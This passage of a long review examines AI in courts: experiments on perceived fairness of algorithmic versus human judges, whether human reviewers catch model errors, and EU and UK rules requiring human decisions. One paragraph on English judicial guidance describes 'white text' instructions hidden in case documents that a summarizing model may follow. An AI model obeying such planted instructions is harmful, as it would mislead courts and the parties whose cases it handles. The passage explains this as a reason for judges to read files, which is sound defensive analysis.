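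On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the procedure 0.47 points less fair when an algorithm decided. A hearing added 0.30 points and understandable reasoning added 0.31. The gap between human and algorithm was not significantly larger for manslaughter sentencing, which calls for moral judgment, than for a camera dispute about a smudge. The type of case affected ratings more than whether a human or an algorithm decided it. The procedure scored 3.6 when a human arbitrator decided the camera dispute and about 4.4 when an algorithm passed sentence.

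The second experiment, in March 2021, had 5,086 participants and used only the bail story. This time the gap was 0.58 points. The table shows the average ratings.

| Bail procedure | Human judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| Reasoning hard to follow | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| Reasoning easy to follow | 4.94 | 4.32 |

Hearings and clear reasoning helped human judges at least as much as they helped the algorithm, so adding them to both did not narrow the gap. The algorithm caught up only when it had both and the human judge had neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It could work for claims that officials now decide on paper with little explanation, but a court that already gives hearings and reasons could add little to make up for using an algorithm.

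To learn why participants felt this way, the researchers also had them rate four other qualities of the procedure. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. Beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and beliefs about whether John could voice his arguments for 2%. These shares depend on statistical assumptions that nobody can check, but they suggest that people prefer a human judge largely because they expect better decisions, and that participants expected this even though the researchers had vouched for the algorithm.

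Participants read in the stories that the hearing let the judge or algorithm evaluate John's "credibility and emotions". Some of the hearing's benefit may therefore come from the belief that watching people reveals whether they are honest, which research on lie detection does not support. Participants were also reading about a stranger's loss, before ChatGPT made talking to a machine ordinary.

### When a human signs off

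Few governments propose to remove judges, so a more realistic question is how people see a judge who uses a model. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, July 2026) tested this in two experiments with 7,651 participants. They evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. The researchers also varied how thorough the review was.

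Even minimal human review eliminated the fairness gap among White and conservative participants, but it only narrowed the gap among Black liberals. This may be because people who expect human judges to be biased are less reassured by a judge's signature. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) also found that people rated AI judges as less fair than human judges but viewed joint decisions much like human ones.

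This helps courts that want to use AI, but it also makes public opinion a less reliable check on them. Suppose a model gets 150 of 1,000 bail cases wrong, and a judge reviews each of the 1,000 for ten seconds and changes nothing. All 150 defendants still get the wrong decision. Yet if the survey results carry over, the public will consider this procedure as fair as one in which the judge decides every case without AI. Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the risk that nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate.

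More careful reviews would also cost a court money without gaining it any public approval. People's ratings of fairness do not show whether careful reviewers catch a model's errors.

### What a reason is worth

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested whether explaining a decision matters more than who makes it. They had 4,250 people in Germany read three official letters, about a daycare place, a university application and an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister. Each letter either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

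The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, for example, some said only that there was no place for the child. Others said that the city had followed "the applicable regulations", or gave the general rule for allocating places. The most informative letters also explained that the daycare centers the mother had chosen were full, or that she could have had a place if she had considered centers farther away. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the fairness rating, on a 7-point scale, compared with a letter that gave none.

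| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" only | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Why this applicant was unsuccessful | +0.82 | +1.22 |
| What would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |

The gap between human and automated decisions was at least 0.47 points when the letter gave no reason or only a general one, and about 0.2 points when it discussed the individual case. An automated decision that explained why the applicant was unsuccessful scored about 0.6 points higher than a human decision with no explanation. So an agency that wants its decisions to seem fair may achieve more by improving its letters than by keeping officials to make the decisions.

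These results look more favorable to machines than the American ones, probably because the German participants got a reason for the decision. The American participants read that someone could trace how the algorithm had reached its decision, but not what the reason was.

However, the sentence about applicable regulations also raised the ratings, even though it gave the applicant no information. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, so the study can't show whether a real system's explanations would be true. A model could write a convincing letter that had little to do with how it reached the decision, and the applicant would have no way to tell.

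### Offenders who choose the machine

People may judge differently when they are the ones facing punishment. In *Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025), participants played a game for real money. Each received 200 points and decided how many to put into a shared project. Anyone who gave fewer than all 200 had to pay a penalty, and could choose whether a computer or another participant would impose it.

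One version had two scales of penalties, so a player who gave only half would lose either 95 or 150 points. The computer picked a scale at random, while the human chose one. Players who had broken the rule badly preferred the computer when they didn't know how severe the penalty would be. They may have expected a person to be angry with them.

Players generally rated human and computer penalties as equally fair, except that they considered the milder penalty fairer when a human chose it. When the computer imposed that penalty, it did so by chance. People seem to value leniency more when someone has decided to show it, though the worst offenders preferred not to depend on leniency. The stakes were a few euros, so defendants facing prison might choose differently.

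### Someone who could stand in your place

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend human judges and jurors on grounds that do not depend on public opinion or accuracy. They argue that in a democracy people govern themselves, so those who judge others should be exposed to the same kind of judgment. They call this role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a neighbor of theft knows that other neighbors could one day try her, and she decides with the thought "there but for the grace of god" in mind. Nobody can put a model on trial or send it to prison, and they suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants.

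In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that this shared vulnerability makes mercy easier, and that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. A model can recommend a shorter sentence, but in their view that differs from being spared by someone who might need mercy too.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same things in another way. For example, one reason to subject judges to the law is that people who are exempt from it may apply it carelessly or to their own advantage. A model has no property to protect and no friends to favor. If the only reason for role-reversibility is to guard against such human weaknesses, a judge without those weaknesses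 doesn't need it. To answer this, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson have to hold that being judged by an equal is valuable in itself.

Existing courts don't fully meet this standard either. An immigration judge who is a citizen can order a deportation without risk of facing one. People also find it easier to imagine themselves in the place of someone they like. The judges in the war-crimes experiment may have done this with the repentant Horvat but not with Vuković. The argument is mainly about juries, and it works best there.

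### Someone who understands the reasons

Another argument concerns dignity. Tamez and Symons observe in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* that recent debates tend to connect dignity with the intrinsic value of each person. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron holds that law respects people by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. A court that respects a defendant in this way must be able to consider what he says, and perhaps only something that understands him can do that.

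Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks a model fails on this point, though he rejects the argument from role-reversibility. He imagines a "syntax monster" that studies patterns in legal texts until it can predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. It rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the monster can truthfully answer only that certain characters tend to follow others in certain texts. That explains where the ruling came from but gives Tom no reason to pay. The argument's premises are that a ruling must rest on a reason that could justify it and that a system that works by correlation has no such reasons, only statistical patterns.

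The second premise is the weaker one. An account of the neurons firing in a judge's brain would be equally useless to Tom, but we don't conclude from this that the judge has no reasons. A current model asked the same question would talk about the debt, and might change its answer if Tom produced a receipt. Ebrahimi Afrouzi anticipates part of this reply. He defines the monster as something that can only predict text, and says that it may not be reasoning even if people could describe it that way. But this leaves open whether current models are like the monster, and philosophers disagree about what would settle that.

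A court can test whether stated reasons affect a decision more easily with a model than with a human judge. It can change the fact given as decisive in the model's output, rerun the case and see whether the result changes. Human judges rarely face such a test, and the war-crimes experiment suggests that some would fail it.

Having a human judge also doesn't guarantee that anyone considers what the defendant has to say. The defendants in the mid-Atlantic bail hearings received little respect, if respect means listening and responding.

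### Someone to hold responsible

Accountability is a more practical reason to want a human judge. The argument rests on the assumptions that a person who suffers an injustice is entitled to an answer from whoever caused it, and that decision-makers take more care when they may have to give one. Unlike a model, which loses nothing by apologizing, a human judge can feel ashamed of a bad decision.

But people who want accountability may want any of three things, and they don't all require a human to decide the case:

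- **An appeal.** A losing party can appeal a model's decision to a human court, just as people now appeal the decisions of other judges.
- **Removal.** A government can withdraw a bad model in a day. Removing a bad judge is much harder, and deliberately so, because judges who are easy to remove are easy to intimidate.
- **Blame.** This does require a person, but it could be the official who chose the model and decided to keep using it.

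Human judges are also less accountable than the argument suggests. In the United States, people generally cannot sue a judge for a wrong decision, even a careless one. And putting a human in charge of a model can place the blame on the wrong person. Chen and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and others, which found that people blame drivers more than their automated cars when both make mistakes. A judge who has ten seconds to review each recommendation could similarly be blamed for errors that the agency made almost inevitable through its choice of model and workload.

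It is harder to tell who is responsible when a developer trains a model, an agency buys it and a clerk runs it. A law could solve this by making a named official responsible for all of the model's decisions. That official would need the power to inspect the model and switch it off, but would not have to hear each case.

### An official who can refuse

A government that makes unjust laws or gives unjust orders needs many people to carry them out. A judge can refuse, resign, or interpret the law as narrowly as its words allow. Even a few refusals can slow the government down and draw public attention. This argument assumes that some officials will recognize an injustice and act on it, and that a model would not.

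Judges do not often refuse to apply a law. Many would apply one they disliked, as Norton said she would, and courts under many oppressive governments have enforced terrible laws. Officials can also refuse to carry out just laws, so the power to refuse helps only if the people who hold it are better than the orders they receive. After the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, some judges and many other officials in the South resisted for years.

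Developers can also train models to refuse, and a model might do so more consistently than a frightened judge. But a government that runs its own model can retrain or replace it, and every copy will then comply. To get the same result from a thousand judges, the government would have to persuade, threaten or dismiss them one at a time, and other people would probably notice. The protection comes from having many independent judges, and it doesn't require their moral judgment to be better on average than a model's.

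### If models were always more accurate

If models became more accurate than judges on every measurable outcome, much of the fairness gap would probably disappear, since more than half of it came from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness. Chen and colleagues think the gap might even reverse where records can prove that algorithms decide better. Such proof is possible for missed court dates, but harder for sentencing, where people disagree about the right answer.

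Accountability would still require someone to answer for the model, but it would give little reason for that person to decide each case. The argument about reasons would be unaffected, but it would still be only as strong as the claim that models have no real reasons.

The role-reversibility argument would also still apply, because Henderson and Brennan-Marquez say it justifies keeping some human judgment even if machines are better "in every utilitarian sense". But keeping it would then harm some defendants more than others. If human juries wrongly convicted 20 innocent people in every 1,000 trials and a model convicted 10, ten more innocent people would go to prison so that equals could judge them. They might reasonably prefer the model. Letting each defendant choose would respect that preference, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks the whole community has an interest in citizens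 judging one another.

The argument from refusal, that a human judge can refuse to apply an unjust law, would grow stronger if models became more accurate. Researchers measure a judge's accuracy against what the law requires or what it tells the judge to predict, so if the law is unjust, a more accurate model will carry out the injustice more reliably.

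## Does a human reviewer correct a model's mistakes?

Governments that use a model to help decide cases often have a person review its output and expect that person to catch its mistakes. This oversight protects people only if reviewers can tell the model's wrong answers from its right ones.

Reviewers can fail in two ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A judge over-relies by approving a jail recommendation based on another person's criminal record, and under-relies by overruling an accurate prediction because the defendant looks shifty. Simply telling reviewers to trust the model less won't solve the problem, because they may then reject more of its correct advice too.

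### When an override helps

Suppose a model recommends granting or refusing each of 1,000 claims and gets 800 right. A reviewer who overrides 200 recommendations at random will, on average, reverse 160 right ones and 40 wrong ones. Because there are only two possible outcomes, this corrects 40 mistakes and introduces 160 new ones.

Another reviewer overrides the model only when a document contradicts it. This happens in 33 cases, and the document is right in 30 of them.

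| Reviewer | Mistakes corrected | Right decisions undone | Right decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Overrides 200 cases at random | 40 | 160 | 680 |
| Overrides only on a document | 30 | 3 | 827 |

Review raises accuracy only if the model was wrong in more than half the cases the reviewer overrides, which is harder to achieve when the model is more accurate. If the model is right 80% of the time, the reviewer must be more than four times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the model is right 95% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely.

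Lie detection is an especially bad task for a reviewer. A reviewer who replaced a classifier's verdict with their own impression whenever the two differed would be exactly as accurate as without the classifier, which is about 54% for the average person.

### Rejecting confident accusations

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere in which software alone classified 69% of statements correctly. When people could overrule or adjust its verdicts, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing.

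In their own experiment, Loconte and colleagues asked 373 people to each judge ten written accounts, half of them false, of events such as an operation or a car crash. Each account came with a reason the writer might have had to lie, such as a bigger insurance payment, and a verdict from an invented AI system, shown on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true). Participants gave their own verdicts on an identical slider. About half of them saw a system that was right 89% of the time, the rest saw one that was right 54% of the time, and the researchers told each group how accurate its system was.

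Participants moved an average of 17 points toward believing the writer when the more accurate system labeled an account a lie, but only about 3 points toward disbelief when it labeled an account true. The higher the system's confidence that someone was lying, the further participants moved from its verdict.

The researchers measured how well people and systems told truth from lies using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true account receives a more truthful rating than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. The accurate system scored 0.90 by itself, but participants who saw its verdicts scored only 0.76. Participants who saw the weak system's verdicts scored 0.57, not significantly better than the system's own 0.54.

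The slider may explain some of the participants' reaction to the system's confidence. If the system's marker is at −45, a participant has 5 points on one side and 95 on the other, so anyone with an independent opinion will tend to choose a point far from it. But the slider was symmetrical, so it doesn't explain why people moved so much further from accusations than from verdicts of honesty. Loconte and colleagues suggest that participants presumed honesty and were wary of the social consequences of a false accusation. Participants who thought they were better than the system at spotting lies also departed from it more.

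A court might accept some loss of accuracy to avoid calling honest people liars. Suppose 200 of 1,000 witnesses are lying and a system correctly classifies 89% of each group. It will accuse 178 liars and 88 honest witnesses. A reviewer who rejects half the accusations at random will clear 44 honest witnesses and 89 liars. Some courts would make that trade, but they could do so without a reviewer by raising the system's threshold for an accusation.

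The participants had nothing at stake, and no real text classifier has been shown to be 89% accurate on testimony. Other people have made the opposite mistake. Loconte and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which participants who chose to see an algorithm's predictions followed its accusations more readily than those who had to see them.

### Following a recommendation in Kentucky

In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending how judges should use defendants' risk scores, which judges could already see. If a defendant's predicted risk was low or moderate, the policy recommended that the judge not require money bail, which a defendant must pay to leave jail. It made no such recommendation for defendants with high scores.

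Albright separated the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction by comparing how decisions changed for defendants just below the high-risk cutoff and for similar defendants just above it. Lenient decisions for those just below it rose by about 40%. Some of that rise could have come from another part of the policy, which required judges to consider the risk scores. Albright estimates that judges had used the scores in about 80% of cases before the policy. After allowing for this, she attributes a rise of 30–40% to the recommendation.

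She also looked at people charged with minor offenses who had no past convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. Judges could see without a score that these defendants were low-risk, yet the share who received lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge takes for a mistake. If someone released without money bail commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it, while a judge who departed from it takes the blame alone. Her results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since judges may also have followed the recommendation because they took it as official policy. The effect may not last, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research by Megan Stevenson in which Kentucky judges adjusted to the recommendations and then gradually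 returned to their earlier practice.

The study suggests that a reviewer who suspects a recommendation is mistaken has a personal reason to approve it anyway, because following it protects the reviewer. A recommendation to jail someone would protect a judge in the same way. The study does not show that judges approved mistakes, since more lenient bail decisions aren't necessarily worse.

Elsewhere judges often override recommendations, and in the mid-Atlantic city described earlier, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed mostly American research on risk tools and concluded that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They found little evidence about when overrides help.

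### Parole officers who chose stricter supervision

Some of the evidence more favorable to human review comes from Georgia, where an algorithm gives each person released on parole a score from 1 to 10 and recommends how closely to supervise them. Parole officers can override the recommendation. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to a cutoff between two levels of supervision. Officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended for 1,254 of them and looser supervision for 941.

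About 61% of the whole group were arrested again within three years. When officers supervised people more strictly than the algorithm recommended, the rate was 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower than for similar people whose officers followed the recommendation. Supervising people less strictly than recommended made no significant difference.

But an override here changes what happens to the parolee. If close supervision prevents crime, an officer who picked people for it at random would also see fewer arrests. The result for looser supervision partly answers this objection. If supervision helped everyone equally, reducing it should have led to more arrests. It didn't, which suggests that officers chose well when deciding whom to supervise less.

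Existing differences between the two groups may also explain some of the estimated benefit. People who got stricter supervision were older on average and had fewer past arrests for felonies, drugs and property crime, which usually go with less reoffending, though they had more arrests for violence. The estimate shrank from 8.0 to 5.2 points as the researchers adjusted for more of these differences, and unmeasured differences might shrink it further. Assamidanov and Powell think the bias instead makes the benefit look smaller, because officers would pick people they considered dangerous for stricter supervision. Powell works for the Georgia department that supervises the parolees.

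### A thousand decisions

Sir Geoffrey Vos doubts that reviewers will have time to disagree. In his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (2026), he imagined a judge presented with 1,000 decisions and predicted that "economic and time pressures will inevitably lead to judicial approval" of the machine's recommendations. AI can produce advice much faster than a judge can check it. In an earlier lecture, *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?* (2024), he credited a French judge, Marc Clément, with seeing that a rule requiring humans to decide is easily defeated, because an official can comply by signing a long list of decisions that a machine has prepared.

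In Los Angeles, when someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can rule for the creditor by default. It must first check that the paperwork meets the law's requirements, with no opponent there to point out errors. A case file runs to about 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court's attorneys average four minutes a case, while the researchers' trained assistants took about 14.

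At 14 minutes each, 1,000 cases would take about 235 hours, or six working weeks. At four minutes each, they would take 67 hours. A judge who had to approve them all in one eight-hour day would have 29 seconds for each.

Even the attorneys' four minutes were not enough to catch every error. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor, and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. Humans made these decisions without the AI system the researchers were building, so having a hurried person decide cases alone, rather than review a model's decisions, would not solve the problem.

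### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that a rule requiring human review can do harm even when the reviewer doesn't. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and found that they depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, usually without evidence that they can. Most of the research he reviewed suggests otherwise. Police in London, for instance, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training people and telling them to check the system don't reliably stop them from relying on it too much, and explaining a model's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

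His larger worry is that the promise of human review helps agencies adopt flawed algorithms. When critics object to an algorithm that makes many errors, the agency replies that a person will have the final say. This quiets the critics, although the person can't reliably correct the errors, and the agency adopts a system it might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. When the system harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official who approved the decision. The public may not object much, since even minimal review does a lot to restore people's sense that a procedure is fair.

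Green also points out a problem with rules that treat constant agreement with a model as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its decisions. If a model is right in 95 of 100 cases, a reviewer who overrides it in 20 cases to look independent must reverse at least 15 correct decisions.

He would make agencies justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that any planned human review works, and let the public approve or reject the plan. This could stop a bad system before it reaches a reviewer, but a good system can still make mistakes in individual cases. It may count missed court dates against a defendant who was in the hospital, and someone still has to be able to correct that decision.

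### Nine jobs for a human in the loop

Part of the difficulty is that lawmakers often don't say what the reviewer is for. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine reasons to involve a person in an automated decision:

| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adapt a decision to unusual circumstances or counter bias |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency |
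| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision more legitimate |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people affected |
| Accountability | Bear legal liability or blame |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something, or represent human values |
| Friction | Slow decisions down |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system |

A person can do one of these jobs well and another badly. An official who patiently explains a refusal to the applicant may not know whether the model was right to recommend it. Some of these jobs also conflict, since a reviewer who is meant to slow decisions down will look inefficient to a manager who counts cases.

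Holding a person accountable for a system is dangerous when they have little control over it. Crootof and colleagues describe the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had switched an unreliable navigation system to manual without knowing that this removed safeguards, and the indicator showing which station was steering was too small for the crew to notice. The Navy charged him with homicide, then committed almost half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also warns that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and argues that the law should avoid making that person a scapegoat.

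### What defenders of oversight reply

Some reviewers do catch errors, and Green himself acknowledges an example. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which families to investigate, and an evaluation found that they overrode many of the algorithm's mistakes.

Defenders of human review can also argue that accuracy is only one of the nine reasons for involving a person, so a reviewer who never improves a decision may still be worth having. That argument is fair if the law openly states that the reviewer is there for other reasons, but it doesn't justify a rule presented as protecting people from errors.

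Crootof and colleagues agree that humans in the loop often fail, but they blame careless design and want lawmakers to regulate the whole system, including the reviewer's job. They also warn against having no human error correction, citing an automated system in Michigan. Green doesn't want to leave decisions to algorithms alone either, but disagrees with them about how often agencies can create the conditions in which review works, and whether to trust agencies to do so before they have shown they can.

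### What a useful reviewer needs

A reviewer must override the model's wrong recommendations far more often than its right ones to raise accuracy, so the reviewer needs a way to tell them apart. The best way is to check independent evidence, such as the hospital record. A reviewer who sees only the model's summary will miss any fact the summary leaves out.

Recent experiments suggest that what the reviewer sees matters a great deal. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether sentences were factually correct. Seeing a model's full output made them more likely to accept its mistakes. Seeing only its search results, or two opposing arguments, did not, but people shown this material did no better than people without help when the model was right. The researchers suspect that participants ignored it.

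Worledge and colleagues had more success with an assistant that gives a recommendation on each of seven legal requirements and highlights the supporting lines in the file. In a test with 66 law students, those using it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement than those working alone, and 25.9% faster. On requirements that took a lot of searching through documents, errors fell by as much as 62%. Reviewers can check the highlighted lines against the file, unlike the explanations Green criticizes. The test shows that the assistant improved human review, but it doesn't show whether the humans improved on the AI, because it only compared students with and without the assistant.

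The Los Angeles design also gives reviewers a defined task. They can use the file to answer a narrow question, such as whether a sworn statement supports the date of the last payment. This takes less time than judging whether the whole decision is right, which could require redoing the case.

Another way to save time is to send people only the cases in which the model is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this with 122 test questions. The model was wrong on 76 of them, so reviewers spent their effort where mistakes were common. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had right. On questions it had wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be chance, so the help did not clearly make people better at catching mistakes. Reviewers also never see the mistakes the model makes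 confidently, because those cases aren't sent to them.

Reviewers need the authority to depart from a recommendation and must be able to use it without suffering for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that, where managers measure how many cases staff complete, overriding a recommendation should not harm a reviewer's career. Volunteers in an experiment don't put their careers at risk, so Albright's judges are better evidence that the personal risk of going against a recommendation matters.

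Finally, someone has to check whether the reviewer's overrides were right. Without that feedback, reviewers can't learn which of their doubts to trust, and a court can't tell whether review is helping. Loconte and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which combining people with AI tended to help on tasks where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. Human review that reduces a court's errors now may therefore increase them as models improve.

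A court could test whether reviewers catch a model's mistakes by planting recommendations it knows to be wrong among the real ones, and withdrawing them before they take effect. If reviewers caught 40 of 100, their true catch rate would probably be between 30% and 50%. The court would also have to count how often reviewers rejected recommendations it knew to be right. When a model is right 95% of the time, reviewers who catch 40% of its mistakes still lower overall accuracy if they reject more than about 2% of its correct recommendations.

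This works for questions like whether a debt is too old, because the court can establish the answer in advance. It would rarely work for judging whether a witness is lying or a defendant is sorry, because courts seldom know the true answer.

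## Where do courts and laws now require a human?

The best-known legal rule against leaving decisions entirely to machines is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The article, which Vos quotes in his Edinburgh lecture, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously.

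The rule has three exceptions. An organization may fully automate a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorizes it and includes suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result. Article 22 therefore seems to assume that a human will listen and can correct a bad decision. But it does not guarantee anyone a human judge, because a parliament could pass a law that lets a model decide small debt claims alone. (A separate EU directive has a similar rule for criminal cases.)

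### What counts as "solely" automated

Organizations could easily avoid Article 22 if a clerk's signature were enough to make a decision human. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a computed score of her likelihood of repaying. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could have avoided the rule by attributing the decision to the bank, which could not have explained the score.

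By the same reasoning, having a judge approve a model's recommendations might not be enough if the judge relied on them heavily. However, the case was about lending, and the court's test concerns how much someone relies on a score, not whether they checked it. A careful reviewer will usually agree with an accurate model, so careful review could fail the test just as no review would.

A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of a credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used in the automated decision. Providing a mathematical formula would not be enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be. In the German experiment on official letters, that kind of explanation made automated decisions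 seem much fairer. This right protects something people value, but a machine could provide the explanation.

### The AI Act's rules for courts

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on "high-risk" uses of AI. Vos (2025), in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, notes that these include systems that help a court research the facts and the law, interpret them, or apply the law to a case, as well as similar tools for arbitration and other alternatives to court. He says the wording may cover only systems that advise judges, but he would be surprised if it left out systems that make the decision.

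Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons". The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject an output and stop the system. Another article requires the court or agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These provisions are based on the assumption that people can correct a machine, and they give reviewers some of what they need to be useful. But they set no minimum time for a review, and they don't require the court to show that its reviewers catch errors.

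The Act's clearest statement about judges is in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start. According to the recital, AI may support judges but should not replace them, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't create a duty by itself. No article of the Act forbids outright a machine from deciding a case.

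None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them. According to the National Law Review's July 2026 report, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for courts, police and border authorities, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

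### Lie detectors and emotion readers

The AI Act also classes "polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk when police or migration, asylum and border authorities use them. It does not ban them, so an authority may use one if other EU or national law allows it.

The Act is stricter about systems that infer emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data. Since February 2025 it has banned them in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it classifies them as high-risk. A recital cites serious concerns about the science, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations.

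An employer therefore may not use a webcam to judge whether a worker is anxious, but a border authority may be allowed to use similar video to judge whether an asylum seeker is lying. The scientific objection applies at least as strongly at the border, where officials meet people from many cultures and a mistake can do far more harm. Human oversight is a weak safeguard here because an officer watching the same face has little ability to tell whether the machine is right. Oversight would help more if the officer had to find documentary evidence or a contradiction in the person's account before acting on the result.

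### Reading the file in England and Wales

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (October 2025) applies to judges, tribunal members and their staff in England and Wales. It makes judges "personally responsible" for material produced in their name and instructs them to check any information from an AI tool before relying on it. It also states that "Judges must always read the underlying documents" and that AI tools may help but "cannot replace direct judicial engagement with evidence".

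The rule about documents is more useful than a general duty to supervise because a judge who reads the file can notice a fact that the model's summary left out. Reading the file also protects against "white text", which is instructions hidden in a document in white type on a white background. A model that summarizes the document may follow these instructions, but they don't affect a judge, who can't see them.

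The guidance also advises judges not to use AI for legal analysis, because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That advice will become outdated once chatbots can do so. By August 2026, Vos was calling the general quality of what language models produce "remarkable". The case for reading the documents is less likely to become outdated, because even an excellent summary has to leave things out.

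Nobody outside the judge's office can easily tell whether a judge has followed the guidance, because judges do not generally have to disclose the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. A losing party may never learn if the judge read only a summary. Vos thinks it "possible, even perhaps likely" that some judges will be tempted to go beyond what the guidance allows.

### Consent to a machine

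In his Sydney lecture *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (2026), Vos argued that courts should not impose a machine's decision on anyone without their "fully informed consent". This is his view of what the rule of law requires, and no legislature has enacted it. He also thinks the existing right to a human decision is so deeply rooted that only legislation could change it.

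Vos accepts that people already live with many machine decisions. His example is eBay, which resolves 60 million disputes a year, reportedly 90% of them without human intervention. But a buyer who loses on eBay can still go to court. In his 2025 speech, Vos called judicial decisions "the end of the road", because a court is where people challenge the decisions others have made about them.

His rule doesn't assume that human judges are more accurate than machines. He expects machines to become at least as reliable in many areas, and suggests that people might first choose them for largely mechanical tasks such as valuing shares or assessing damages for an injury. Anyone who prefers a human would still be entitled to one. The rule therefore protects the value a human decision has for the person being judged, and lets that person decide how much it matters.

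Consent to a machine's decision means less if the alternative is bad. Vos imagines litigants choosing between a machine that decides in minutes, at little or no cost, and a human judge who takes months or years. An injured worker who can't pay the rent may feel unable to wait. A government could also push more people toward the machine by letting the queue for human judges grow.

The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar problem in *Mutu and Pechstein v Switzerland* (2018). The speed skater Claudia Pechstein had to accept arbitration of her disputes or give up competing professionally. The court held that she had not freely accepted arbitration, so it had to offer the guarantees of a fair hearing. A litigant facing a long wait has more choice than Pechstein did, but the case suggests that signing a consent form would not always count as free consent.

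### Can an AI be an "independent and impartial tribunal"?

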